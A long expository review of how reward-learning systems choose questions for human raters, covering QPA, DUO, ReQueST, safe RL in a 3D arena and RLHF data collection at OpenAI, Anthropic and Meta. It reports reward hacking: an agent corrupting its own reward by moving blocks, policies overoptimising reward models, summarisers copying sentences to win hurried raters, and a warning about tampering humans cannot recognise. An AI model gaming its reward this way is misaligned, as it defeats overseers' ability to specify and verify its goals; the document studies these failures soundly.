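### Whether better behaviour stays undiscovered

An agent that gets feedback only on its current behaviour may settle for a mediocre strategy. Hu and colleagues tested whether drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the agent's whole history would help it find parts of the task with high rewards. Performance on the locomotion tasks declined. The researchers argue that asking such questions turns up good behaviour only by chance and otherwise wastes feedback.

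But the experiment sampled past behaviour at random, and the concern is good behaviour that the agent rarely or never shows. Suppose an agent usually reaches its goal in twelve steps but takes a nine-step shortcut in one attempt out of a hundred. The chance that its latest ten attempts include the shortcut is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%, and the chance for its latest hundred is about 63%. If the reward model scores the shortcut too low, training makes it rarer, and clips that could correct the error become harder to find.

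When the reward model overrates a behaviour, the agent shows it more often, so questions about recent behaviour usually lead raters to correct the error, as with the loopholes in the 2018 Atari experiments. Such questions therefore protect better against overrating than against underrating.

Hu and colleagues reply that the training algorithm should find new behaviour. Their algorithm gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions random, and anything new the agent tries enters the small buffer, where raters may see it. QPA did worse when the team removed the bonus. Random variation can be enough where small changes bring small gains, as with a simulated cheetah whose reward rises steadily with its speed. It would help much less in a game like Montezuma's Revenge. Other researchers had already tried a more direct remedy, which was to ask raters about behaviour the agent had not yet shown.

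### Relevance, disagreement and variety together

QPA chooses questions at random from its small buffer, so it may ask ones whose answers the reward model already predicts well. It also ignores older experience that still resembles what the agent does now. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addressed both weaknesses by filtering possible questions in three stages.

In the first stage, the program scores each stored trajectory by adding up the log-probabilities that the current policy gives to its actions. It drops trajectories with below-average scores and samples the rest more often the higher they score. An old trajectory can therefore still supply questions if the current policy would probably act the same way.

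The second stage selects pairs on which the reward models disagree. It discards any pair for which all the models predict the same winner, then ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest prediction. As with variance, a pair gets no priority if every model predicts near-even odds.

The last stage removes near-duplicates. The program computes the difference in predicted reward at every step for each pair, groups pairs with similar patterns, and asks the rater about one pair from each group.

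Feng and colleagues compared DUO with five methods, including PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, on three locomotion and four robot-arm tasks. DUO did best on most of the tasks but fell slightly behind QPA on the cheetah task. All the methods ended up about equally good at opening a door, although DUO learned faster and needed only about 2,760 questions. Removing any of DUO's three stages made the results worse.

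Some of DUO's advantage came from timing. Because it drops near-duplicates, it asks fewer questions per round, so its budget lasts further into training. When Feng and colleagues spread the other methods' questions over a similar period on the quadruped task, all of them improved, but DUO stayed ahead.

They also tested DUO with a human rater, who taught two simulated quadrupeds to stand and wave a hind leg by answering 150 questions for each. The quadruped trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, whereas the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. The test used only one rater, who already knew the task, and did not include QPA, the closest competitor.

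### Reward functions that rank behaviour alike

A selection rule can also waste questions on differences between reward functions that would never affect behaviour. Suppose one reward function scores three routes 1, 2 and 3, another scores them 1, 2 and 4, and a third scores them 3, 2 and 1. The first two rank the routes identically, so if the aim is to find the best route, it helps to rule out the third function but not to tell the first two apart. The information-gain score from the first section gives credit for both, because it measures only how much an answer narrows down the reward model's parameters.

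Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the developer specify which differences matter. An acquisition function is a formula that scores possible questions. Theirs uses a similarity measure $f$ between two reward functions, which can, for example, compare how they rank a set of behaviours. The program samples many reward functions that fit the answers so far and chooses the question that maximises

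$$\sum_{a} \frac{\sum_{i,j} p_i(a)\, p_j(a)\, f_{ij}}{\sum_{k} p_k(a)}$$

Here $a$ is a possible answer, $p_i(a)$ is the probability of that answer if sampled function $i$ is the true one, and $f_{ij}$ is the similarity between functions $i$ and $j$. For each answer, the numerator gives more weight to pairs of functions that both predict it. The formula favours questions whose answers should leave the functions that still fit as similar as possible in the chosen respect. Information gain is a special case for a particular choice of $f$.

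The developer can compute the similarity on behaviour from the setting where the reward model will be used, even if the questions come from somewhere else. This builds coverage into the choice of questions. Ellis and colleagues tested it in three cases of transfer, using simulated answers:

- In an artificial problem, 10 of the 15 features that determined the reward had a different distribution in the new setting.
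- In a feeding task, the program asked about one model of robot arm and needed a reward function for another.
- In a text task, the questions concerned writing quality in a Reddit forum on veterinary advice, and the test used comments from a philosophy forum.

Their criterion beat information gain in all three. A developer could apply the same idea to a changing policy by computing the similarity on its latest behaviour, which would combine the criterion with the aim of QPA. The published tests used fixed target settings and measured the learned reward functions without training a policy on them. The method also relies on sampling whole reward functions, and Ellis and colleagues left extending it to large neural networks for future work.

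### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, addressed this sampling problem for small neural networks. The computing resources needed to track uncertainty about every parameter grow quickly with network size. A network with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 units, the layer size they used, has 5,377 parameters, so a table of how the uncertainties about them are related has about 29 million entries.

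Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network on a few comparisons and finds the 200 directions in which its parameters changed most. It then tracks uncertainty only along those directions, which cuts the table to 40,000 entries. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the estimate. The program can then sample 100 reward models with little computation and choose the question with the highest information gain.

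PreferenceEKF predicted preferences as well as or better than four alternatives across 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per task, mostly answered by a script. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble. Of the three scores tested for selecting questions, only information gain did at least as well as random selection for every method. On answers from a crowd of human raters, none of the methods predicted preferences well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between the raters.

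Better reward models did not lead to clearly better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, the policies performed similarly under every selection method, as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. Both the questions and the policy training used a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, so the experiments could not show whether more accurate uncertainty estimates help when the policy keeps moving to behaviour that nobody has rated.

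## Hypothetical behaviour, 2019 to 2022: asking before the system acts

The Atari methods and QPA ask raters about things the agent has already done. This is harmless in simulation, where a car can leave the road thousands of times while people work out how to score it. A real robot trained this way would have to drive into a ditch before raters could tell it that doing so is bad. In the DeepMind blog post *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, Leike and Reddy (2019) say this makes earlier methods unsuitable for tasks in which exploration can do damage.

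*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed asking people about behaviour the agent has not yet carried out. In its method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), a program generates clips of things the agent might do and a person labels them. The agent acts only after the reward model has learned from the labels.

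### From recordings to invented clips

ReQueST has five steps:

1. Developers train an environment model on recordings, such as random movements or safe demonstrations by an expert. One part generates plausible starting situations. The other, the dynamics model, predicts what follows each action.
2. A program invents a clip by adjusting a sequence of actions little by little until the predicted result serves one of four aims.
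3. The user labels every step of the clip. In a car-racing game, a step is good if the car reaches a new stretch of road, unsafe if it touches the grass, and otherwise neutral.
4. The program retrains the reward model on all the labels so far and invents new clips. This continues until the user is satisfied with the reward model.
5. Developers deploy an agent that plans ahead. It uses the environment model to imagine the results of many possible action sequences and follows the one with the highest predicted reward.

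A program that is free to invent anything may produce clips that could never happen. ReQueST therefore chooses the clip $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how well the clip serves the current aim, $p$ is its probability under the environment model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on realism. Suppose clip A has $J = 3$ and a log-probability of −20, while the more ordinary clip B has $J = 1$ and a log-probability of −5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, A wins by 1 to 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.2$, B wins by 0 to −1. Leike and Reddy report that the best balance between realistic and informative clips differed from task to task.

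### The four aims

Each aim targets a different kind of mistake in the reward model. The middle column describes clips that the program generated for the car-racing game after the reward model was fully trained.

| Aim | Example in car racing | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| High predicted reward | The car follows the road and takes a bend | Bad behaviour that the reward model overrates |
| Low predicted reward | The car leaves the road as fast as it can | Acceptable behaviour that the reward model underrates, and missing knowledge of unsafe situations |
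| High uncertainty | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down | Gaps in the labels that leave several reward models in disagreement |
| Novelty | The car stands still | Mistakes that all the reward models share because nobody has labelled anything similar |

Searching for hypothetical behaviour with high predicted reward can expose loopholes in the reward model, as training new agents against frozen reward models did in the 2018 Atari experiments. The user can then label that behaviour before any agent has used the loophole.

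On-policy questions seldom show raters anything the agent has learned to avoid. Clips with low predicted reward help with this, but the search for them targets the very lowest scores. If the reward model gives a useful shortcut a mediocre score, the search for uncertainty or novelty is more likely to find it.

The search for novelty does not use the reward models' predictions, so it can find shared mistakes that ensemble disagreement misses. It can also waste questions, as the example of the stationary car suggests. In tests that left out some of the aims, how useful each aim was depended on the task and on how much labelled data the program already had.

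### Tests with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. They compared it with two baselines, asking about random behaviour and asking about behaviour that maximised the predicted reward in the training environment. The second baseline is close to on-policy questioning.

The simplest test was classifying handwritten digits, a task with no sequence of actions, so only the choice of questions mattered. The digits in the test environment differed from those in the training environment. ReQueST had an advantage from the start because its generative model had learned from images of all the digits.

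In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal region on a square map while avoiding a trap near the upper right corner. It started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner during testing. Agents that gathered data by acting in the training environment found the goal at once and stopped exploring, so nobody labelled the trap. ReQueST generated clips in and around the trap for people to label.

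With ReQueST, the agent reached the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of test attempts, while the baselines stayed at 0%. Its crash rate fell from about 90% to almost zero as the number of labels grew, while the baselines kept crashing in 70% to 90% of attempts. The environment model could not be wrong in this test, because the researchers had programmed the rules of movement into it.

Car racing was harder because the environment model had to learn to predict images. ReQueST's agent reached a reward of nearly 1,700, while both baselines stayed below 1,000.

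ReQueST's advantage depended on the test environment differing from the training environment. When Reddy and colleagues tested agents under the same conditions as in training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines or did worse. Labels about parts of a map that an agent never visits do little to help it.

### Human raters and a cliff edge

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors and moved the task to a 3D arena, which the agent saw in first person. The agent had to eat two apples in the open and a third behind a gate that opened when it stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

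Twenty contractors worked eight hours each and together recorded 15,000 short trajectories for the environment model. They were told to explore as widely as possible without falling, not simply to collect apples. One contractor then spent ten hours judging 700 imagined clips, so judgments took only about 6% of the human time.

The contractor judged each clip by drawing a curve while watching it. The curve's height showed how well the agent was doing at each moment. It rose as the agent approached an apple and was at the bottom when the agent got too close to the edge. The first 500 clips showed random actions. The program then synthesised 200 more, half to have high predicted reward and half to have low, and did not use the other two aims.

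The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward produced an agent that ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of which happened when contractors made mistakes while recording.

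Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the environment model and collected new judgments. The agent's safety hardly changed. Raters could evidently teach the agent to avoid the edge even with an environment model trained without any falls, because they marked the agent down as soon as it came close.

A second version of the arena simulated tampering. The distance between two blocks determined the reward the environment sent the agent, so an agent could corrupt its own reward by moving a block. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning pushed the blocks as far apart as possible and barely did the task. Only ReQueST produced an agent able to collect apples there, although that agent touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

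Coverage also mattered for the judgments. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple. When contractors used the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral" instead of curves, the reward model could learn the goal of the task only from these few clips, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Curves worked better because contractors also used them to give credit for getting closer to an apple.

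Even with curves, the reward model's error on held-back judgments poorly predicted how well the agent would perform. Rahtz and colleagues attributed this partly to coverage, because the imagined clips did not represent the situations the agent later met. They ended up choosing the reward model's settings by testing agents in the target environment, which developers could not safely do with a dangerous real task.

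### When the environment model is wrong

An environment model learns from recordings, so it has coverage limits of its own. In the 3D arena, apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. If the blocks were not visible in the first frame, the model could place them anywhere.

Contractors were instructed to draw a score of zero when a scene was too blurred to make out. A harmless view with no apple also scored zero, so a danger hidden in the blur would have counted as harmless.

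Some dangers also arise without warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the cup can go from safe to broken almost instantly. The robot could practise with plastic cups, but the model would then have to generalise from plastic to porcelain.

Developers can avoid invented scenes altogether by asking about stored recordings, as *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) proposes. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound is

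$$\frac{C_T}{\sqrt{N_o}} + \frac{C_R}{\sqrt{N_p}}$$

Here $N_o$ is the number of recorded steps and $N_p$ is the number of questions. The factor $C_T$ grows as the recordings cover the best policy less well, and $C_R$ is a similar measure for the reward model. Four times as many questions would halve the second term and leave the first unchanged. Human answers cannot make up for an environment model trained on recordings that lack the right behaviour. In the paper's tests, its own method of asking about simulated behaviour did better than asking about stored recordings, but the method's guarantee also depends on how well the recordings cover the best policy.

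People may also approve of a clip because of a mistake in the environment model. *RENEW* (2026) describes an agent in a maze whose environment model lets it pass through walls. A rater who wants the agent to reach the exit quickly may prefer a clip in which it takes this shortcut, and the reward model then learns to favour the error. *RENEW* proposes asking raters which of two clips shows physically plausible movement, and using their answers to correct the environment model.

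### Real users in a learned simulator, 2026

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, repeated the car-racing test with human labels. ReQueST took over three minutes to generate each 50-step clip, so the user waited about four hours for the 75 clips used for its best model.

Their alternative is to let a person drive inside the learned simulator. The user plays for five minutes, driving properly but also making deliberate mistakes, and the program takes its clips from that session. With the same kind of labels, this method had a higher average score than ReQueST at every number of labels tested, although the evidence for a difference was weak ($p = 0.06$). The clips were also more varied. A person who knows the task can go straight to the situations that matter, but only if they know where those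 situations occur.

Comparisons between clips worked better than step-by-step labels for the same user time. In the full method, DROPJ, the user also reports whether either clip is unsafe, and the program treats a preference based on safety as stronger than one based on speed. With 500 answers, which took about an hour, the car left the road significantly less often than with plain comparisons. It also drove more cautiously and covered less of the track.

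Two people in the study each went through 600 questions about invented scenes, and both skipped the same 172, or 29%, because of visual errors in the clips, ambiguity and other reasons. When both answered, they disagreed on about 2% of the questions in which at least one car did something unsafe and 23% of those in which neither did. When the researchers deliberately reversed answers to safety questions, DROPJ broke down once the share of wrong answers passed 15%.

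The environment model could be fairly crude. Kazantzidis and colleagues had trained it on 600 recorded drives, but with only 25 the car still stayed on the road most of the time, even though the model could barely generate images of bends. With ten drives, the car could hardly steer. Changing the colour of either the grass or the road did little harm, but changing both made performance much worse, probably because the reward model had learned to tell grass from road by colour.

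Scripted raters cannot reveal most of these problems. A script bases its answers on the true reward, which is defined for real events but not for a half-drawn car. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), which also tests questions about imagined behaviour, fits a substitute reward function that ranks the imagined trajectories as the true reward would. A script can then answer the questions, but blurred pictures still won't cause it to make the mistakes a human rater might.

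### Whether to ask before or after

Hu and colleagues found that it wastes labels to ask raters about behaviour the agent no longer shows. In ReQueST, raters judge behaviour the agent has never shown, and in the navigation test this worked far better than having them judge what the agent was doing. The results are compatible because the reward models were used for different purposes.

Hu and colleagues trained and tested their agents under the same conditions, so an agent's recent behaviour was a good guide to what the reward model would have to score next. Recent behaviour was a poor guide in Reddy and colleagues' navigation test because the agent would later start from the opposite corner. When they removed this difference between training and testing, the advantage of invented questions disappeared, as one would expect from Hu and colleagues' argument.

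Labels on behaviour that an agent will never carry out may still be useful, depending on how the agent uses its reward model. In the 3D arena, the agent imagined 128 action sequences each time it planned, chose one and carried out the first half of it. The reward model had to score all 128, and one overrated plan could have sent the agent over the edge. The raters also judged images from the same environment model that the agent planned with, so the reward model scored the same kind of image that people had labelled.

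A question about imagined behaviour can also target what the agent is likely to do later, unlike a question about a clip left over from early training. Pace and colleagues conclude that the most efficient questions narrow down which policy is best. They agree with Hu and colleagues about relevance, even though all their clips are simulated.

The value of asking before the system acts also depends on how much damage a mistake does. In Hu and colleagues' simulations a fall did no damage, so the number of labels was a fair measure of efficiency. If each of the 900 falls in the 3D arena had wrecked a robot, 160 hours of careful recording would have been easy to justify. For a system whose errors are easy to undo, those hours would probably be better spent rating what it actually does.

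Asking in advance also works only if people can recognise the danger when they see it. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems may find ways to tamper that humans cannot recognise, and raters would give a clip of such behaviour a good score whether it was imagined or real.

A developer can use both kinds of question in turn. For small changes after deployment, Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest adding a few new recordings and human preferences, then updating both the environment model and the reward model. The first version of the agent would learn about the worst mistakes from imagined clips, and later updates would use real experience to fill in what the environment model had left out.

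## Summaries and chat assistants since 2019: collecting comparisons in rounds

A language model can write a bad summary without breaking anything, so its developers can generate thousands of responses and show some to raters without needing a simulator. Deciding how often to go back to the raters as training changes the model is harder. Researchers at OpenAI first tried asking raters continuously, then switched to large batches. Anthropic and Meta later collected new comparisons about once a week.

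### Fresh labels on four writing tasks

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI compared questioning raters only at the start with questioning them throughout training. They trained the 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 on four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Raters saw four responses to each prompt and picked the best.

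In the offline runs, raters judged only the original model's responses. In the others, they judged an initial set and then kept rating the current policy's responses until training ended. When a fraction $x$ of training was complete, the share of these later labels that had arrived was

$$1 - (1 - x)^2$$

The team collected about 19% of the labels in the first tenth of training and 1% in the last tenth. They retrained the reward model 19 times during training, each time starting from the original language model and using every label collected so far.

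To compare two finished models, the team took 1,024 prompts per task and let the majority of three raters decide each one.

| Task | Labels per run | Preferred the model trained with fresh labels | Preferred the offline model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuation | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuation | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

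(The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit summaries, which doesn't match its detailed results.)

Fresh labels made no clear difference on the style tasks but seemed to matter for summaries, where the offline model often got facts wrong. The style tasks were probably easier to learn from a few examples, since models trained on 5,000 labels did about as well on them as models trained on 20,000. The reward model evidently didn't need much data to recognise cheerful text, even when the policy had changed.

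With 1,024 prompts, the standard error for the summary result is only about 1.5 percentage points, but this understates the uncertainty because it leaves out differences between training runs. The team could not afford to repeat runs with human raters. On Reddit posts, the model trained with 60,000 fresh labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. More labels are unlikely to have done harm, so chance differences between training runs can probably shift a result by ten points. The lead from fresh labels was larger, at 14 or 15 points above an even split, and it appeared on both summary tasks.

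### The trouble with asking continuously

Despite these results, Ziegler and colleagues decided to stop labelling continuously. Data collection, reward-model training and reinforcement learning ran as one system, and a bug in any part broke the whole process. The researchers often had to switch temporarily to offline training to find it.

Checking the raters' work was also difficult. Scale AI, which supplied them, had to return answers quickly, so by the time it identified a careless rater, some of that person's answers might already have influenced the reward model. Scale also mixed in test questions with known answers, but these used the original model's responses, so the real questions began to look different from the tests as the policy changed.

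In one run, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The instructions told raters to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to stop a run.

Models trained with 60,000 fresh labels also learned a habit the researchers hadn't wanted, copying whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Copied sentences are usually accurate and easy to check, and raters in a hurry may have looked for little else. On the Reddit task, two researchers chose the same summary out of four 61% of the time, while a researcher and a rater agreed only about 40% of the time.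 Like the 2018 Pong raters who cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, these raters gave up-to-date labels but judged by a slightly different standard from the researchers'.

The team had expected continuous labelling to be essential, so it collected the offline labels under the same time pressure. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well offline training could have worked with carefully checked answers.

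As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting comparisons in batches and keeping the reward model fixed between them. Each batch could take as long as quality control required.

### Large batches in 2020

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected comparisons of Reddit summaries in large batches, with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They said they used large batches to improve the labels. They gave raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent regular feedback. Raters chose between two summaries and agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

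Collecting labels in rounds adds a risk that raters' standards change between rounds. To detect this, the researchers included comparisons between summaries from the same early model and human-written ones in most batches. A change in how often raters preferred one source over the other would probably have meant that their standards had shifted, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

Stiennon and colleagues called this approach "offline", but they did keep adding data. Their published label counts show how the coverage grew:

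| Reward model | Comparisons so far | Behaviour rated for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| First | About 10,800 | Human-written summaries and those of an early model |
| Second | About 41,900 | Summaries from better models, some of them picked by the first reward model |
| Third | About 47,100 | Summaries from a policy trained by reinforcement learning |
| Fourth | About 64,700 | Summaries from several policies trained against the third reward model |

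About 12,100 of the 17,600 comparisons added in the last round included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Raters had compared over 4,000 pairs of summaries from one of these policies, which had reached a KL divergence of 19.0 from its starting model. The final policy of the same size reached 18.0. Two policies equally far from the starting model may still behave differently, but comparisons of the starting model's summaries alone would have contained very little behaviour at that distance.

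When choosing questions for raters, Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and did what seemed best at the time.

### Whether a KL penalty replaces fresh labels

The success of batches puzzled some readers, because Christiano and colleagues had concluded from failures like the one in Pong that people must give feedback during training. One proposed explanation was that the Atari agents had no KL penalty, so nothing stopped them from moving away from the behaviour raters had seen. Larger models might also generalise better from the comparisons they had. Others noted that the 2019 language models already had a KL penalty, so the improvement in 2020 had to come from something else, such as better labels or larger models.

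The 2019 experiments are stronger evidence against the KL explanation. Every run with human labels had a KL penalty, and the offline models still lost on both summary tasks. Without the penalty, a model trained to write cheerful text produced strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily". The penalty prevented that kind of collapse, but it gave the model no information about which of two readable summaries was accurate.

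To test how much protection the penalty gives, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against their third reward model with penalties of different strengths and asked raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved under light optimisation but got worse with further optimisation, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human judgment.

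The KL divergence was also sensitive to the strength of the penalty. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.07 raised the divergence from 3.8 to 9.4, and lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 raised it to 19.0. A developer can't tell from the reward model's scores when the policy has moved too far, because those scores keep rising. Finding a safe setting takes human judgments of the new policies, so even a developer who relies on the penalty has to go back to the raters.

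There is better evidence that model size helps. In the 2020 experiments, each doubling of the reward model's size raised its accuracy on held-back comparisons by about 1.8%, while each doubling of the data raised it by about 1.1%. Going from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters is a little over three doublings, which on this trend would raise accuracy as much as collecting about 30 times as many comparisons. But the experiments measured these gains on held-back data, not on a new policy's behaviour.

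The 2020 results and the Pong result are less contradictory than they seem. Each 2020 policy was trained against a fixed reward model, but the later reward models had learned from the responses of earlier policies. The Pong reward model had learned only from an untrained player's behaviour. The 2020 results show that developers can leave long gaps between questions, at least with a KL penalty, but they don't show that one early round is enough. Stiennon and colleagues also did not compare their approach with continuous labelling. They changed the labels, model size and training algorithm together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

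### Weekly updates and scarce good answers

By 2022, developers were applying the method to general chat assistants, which receive a far wider range of prompts than summarisers do. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at every turn.

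Developers went back to the raters partly to collect more examples of good replies. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model trained on the initial model's output learns mostly from low-scoring responses, so its scores can become unreliable for high-scoring ones. Suppose one in a hundred of the initial model's replies is excellent. If developers pair replies at random, both will be excellent in one comparison out of 10,000, and the reward model will learn almost nothing about what separates an excellent reply from a slightly better one. If a later policy gives excellent replies half the time, both replies will be excellent in about 2,500 of 10,000 comparisons.

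Anthropic collected its data in three stages, with better replies at each stage. The first set came from its initial models. For the second, the team generated several replies at a time and used an early reward model to pick the best ones, which raises quality without reinforcement learning. The last set came from policies trained by reinforcement learning. The team updated the reward model and the policies roughly every week, then gave the new policies to the crowdworkers.

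Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained on the fixed dataset. The new data also contained many more high-scoring replies, although Anthropic's own reward models produced the scores. The main comparison didn't isolate the effect of fresh labels, because the weekly data were about 20% larger and the training settings had improved. Bai and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with the same dataset size and settings, which they cite in support of the weekly method. This test is fairer than the 2019 one, but in both, crowdworkers judged models trained on crowdworkers' preferences, so neither can reveal faults that crowdworkers tend to miss.

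The paper also describes a way to detect overoptimisation without new labels. The team split its fixed dataset in half and trained one reward model on each half. It then trained a policy against the first model and scored the policy's outputs with both. The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the first model gave higher scores than the second. Larger reward models were more robust to overoptimisation than smaller ones, which supports the argument that infrequent labelling is safer with a larger reward model.

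But the two halves have the same gaps, so, as with ensemble disagreement, the two models can agree and still be wrong.

Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, the reward grew in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence. Large improvements therefore require the policy to move far from the responses in the first round of data, which a strong KL penalty prevents.

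The weekly updates still left gaps in coverage because the procedure steered the conversations meant to reduce harm in the same direction. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the *more* harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. The conversations got worse as they went on, so they explored bad behaviour thoroughly but contained few examples of a good way to respond. Bai and colleagues believe that this caused subtle problems in training.

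### Harder questions every week

Meta also collected comparisons weekly, but on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports over a million comparisons in 14 batches for its chat models. Later batches were generally larger because Meta hired more raters and the raters got faster with practice. Those batches included more conversations with several turns. Xiong and colleagues report that Meta kept another 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets in the mixture throughout.

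As the models improved, raters marked a much larger share of pairs as negligibly different or unsure, and a smaller share as having a clear winner. Meta attributes this to its procedure, in which raters increasingly had to choose between two good responses.

Raters' answers are less informative when the two responses are nearly tied. If the responses differ by one point of reward, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 73% of raters will pick the better one, and the lead needs about 19 answers to reach two standard errors. If they differ by 0.2 points, the model predicts 55%, and the lead needs about 400 answers. A reward model can pool evidence across similar pairs, so it doesn't need hundreds of answers to every question, but a developer who keeps buying the same number of labels each week will probably learn less from them as the policy improves.

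Near-ties also make it misleading to compare a reward model's accuracy from one round to the next. In the 2020 summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between an early model's summary and a human-written one. They agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same policy after reinforcement learning. If people answer independently, even a perfect reward model could match one person's choices at most 89% of the time when agreement is 80%, and 77% when it is 65%. The team's reward models scored 62% on pairs from their trained policy, but disagreement between people accounts for part of the gap between that and 100%.

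Accuracy may therefore fall from week to week either because the policy has moved beyond the reward model's data or because the questions have become harder for everyone. To tell which, developers can give some of the new pairs to several raters and check how often they agree. New labels should raise accuracy considerably in the first case, but in the second they can't raise it past the limit set by the raters' disagreement.

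### Reward models built for another policy

Collecting comparisons every week is expensive, so many smaller teams use public preference data or a ready-made reward model instead. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports a poor result from a reward model trained on responses from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama and Mistral models. On pairs of responses from the model the developers wanted to train, the reward model agreed with human raters 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The paper attributes this to the change in the kind of responses, and says that other developers keep updating their data to avoid the same problem.

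Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, studied the mismatch more systematically. Their benchmark measures how often a reward model picks the right response out of four. They also trained policies against 17 reward models, starting each time from the publicly available model Tulu 3 8B SFT, and scored those policies on nine tasks such as mathematics and coding.

The policy averaged 54.1 before training against a reward model. Reward models that came from the same line of models as the policy and had learned from similar prompts raised the average to about 60. Whether their benchmark scores were closer to 50 or to 70 made little difference. The policy did much worse when the reward model came from a different starting model or had learned from different prompts. The reward model's starting model mattered most, and some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores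 often failed to improve the policy. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not make up the difference.

Some of the mismatched reward models were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which derives from the same Llama 3.1 base model as the Tulu model. The differences in how the two were trained after that point were enough to cause problems.

The benchmark scores predicted success well when the reward models had a less demanding job, picking the best of several responses. Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses per prompt from the same Tulu model and had each of 113 reward models pick the best. Across the reward models, benchmark scores and task results had a correlation of 0.87. A likely reason for the difference is that picking one of 16 responses can't take a model far from its usual behaviour. A formula in Stiennon and colleagues' paper gives a KL divergence of $\ln 16 - 15/16$, or about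 1.8. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further and keep exploiting the same mistake in the reward model.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe for a good reward model to their own model rather than use the finished reward model. But all their reward models learned from fixed datasets, so the study does not test whether fresh human labels help. They varied which model each reward model was built from, which may affect how the reward model processes text as well as which responses it has seen. The tests also used only one starting policy.

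### How developers refresh comparisons now

The most detailed recent account of repeated collection comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team produced them between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks on average.

After each release, the team draws new questions from what users are currently asking the model:

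1. A filter removes conversations that raise privacy or safety concerns.
2. A program groups prompts with similar meanings and discards near-duplicates.
3. The team adjusts the mixture. At least 10% of the samples must be the first turn of a conversation, for example, and no character may account for more than 3%.
4. Raters compare two replies in a recorded conversation, or chat with a character themselves and compare replies at each turn.
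5. The team discards pairs that differ too much in length or in number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to rely on these.

Like DUO in the robot simulations, this procedure combines relevance with variety, but it applies both criteria to the prompts. The replies come from a pool of models or are made by following instructions to rewrite another reply, so they are not always strictly on-policy.

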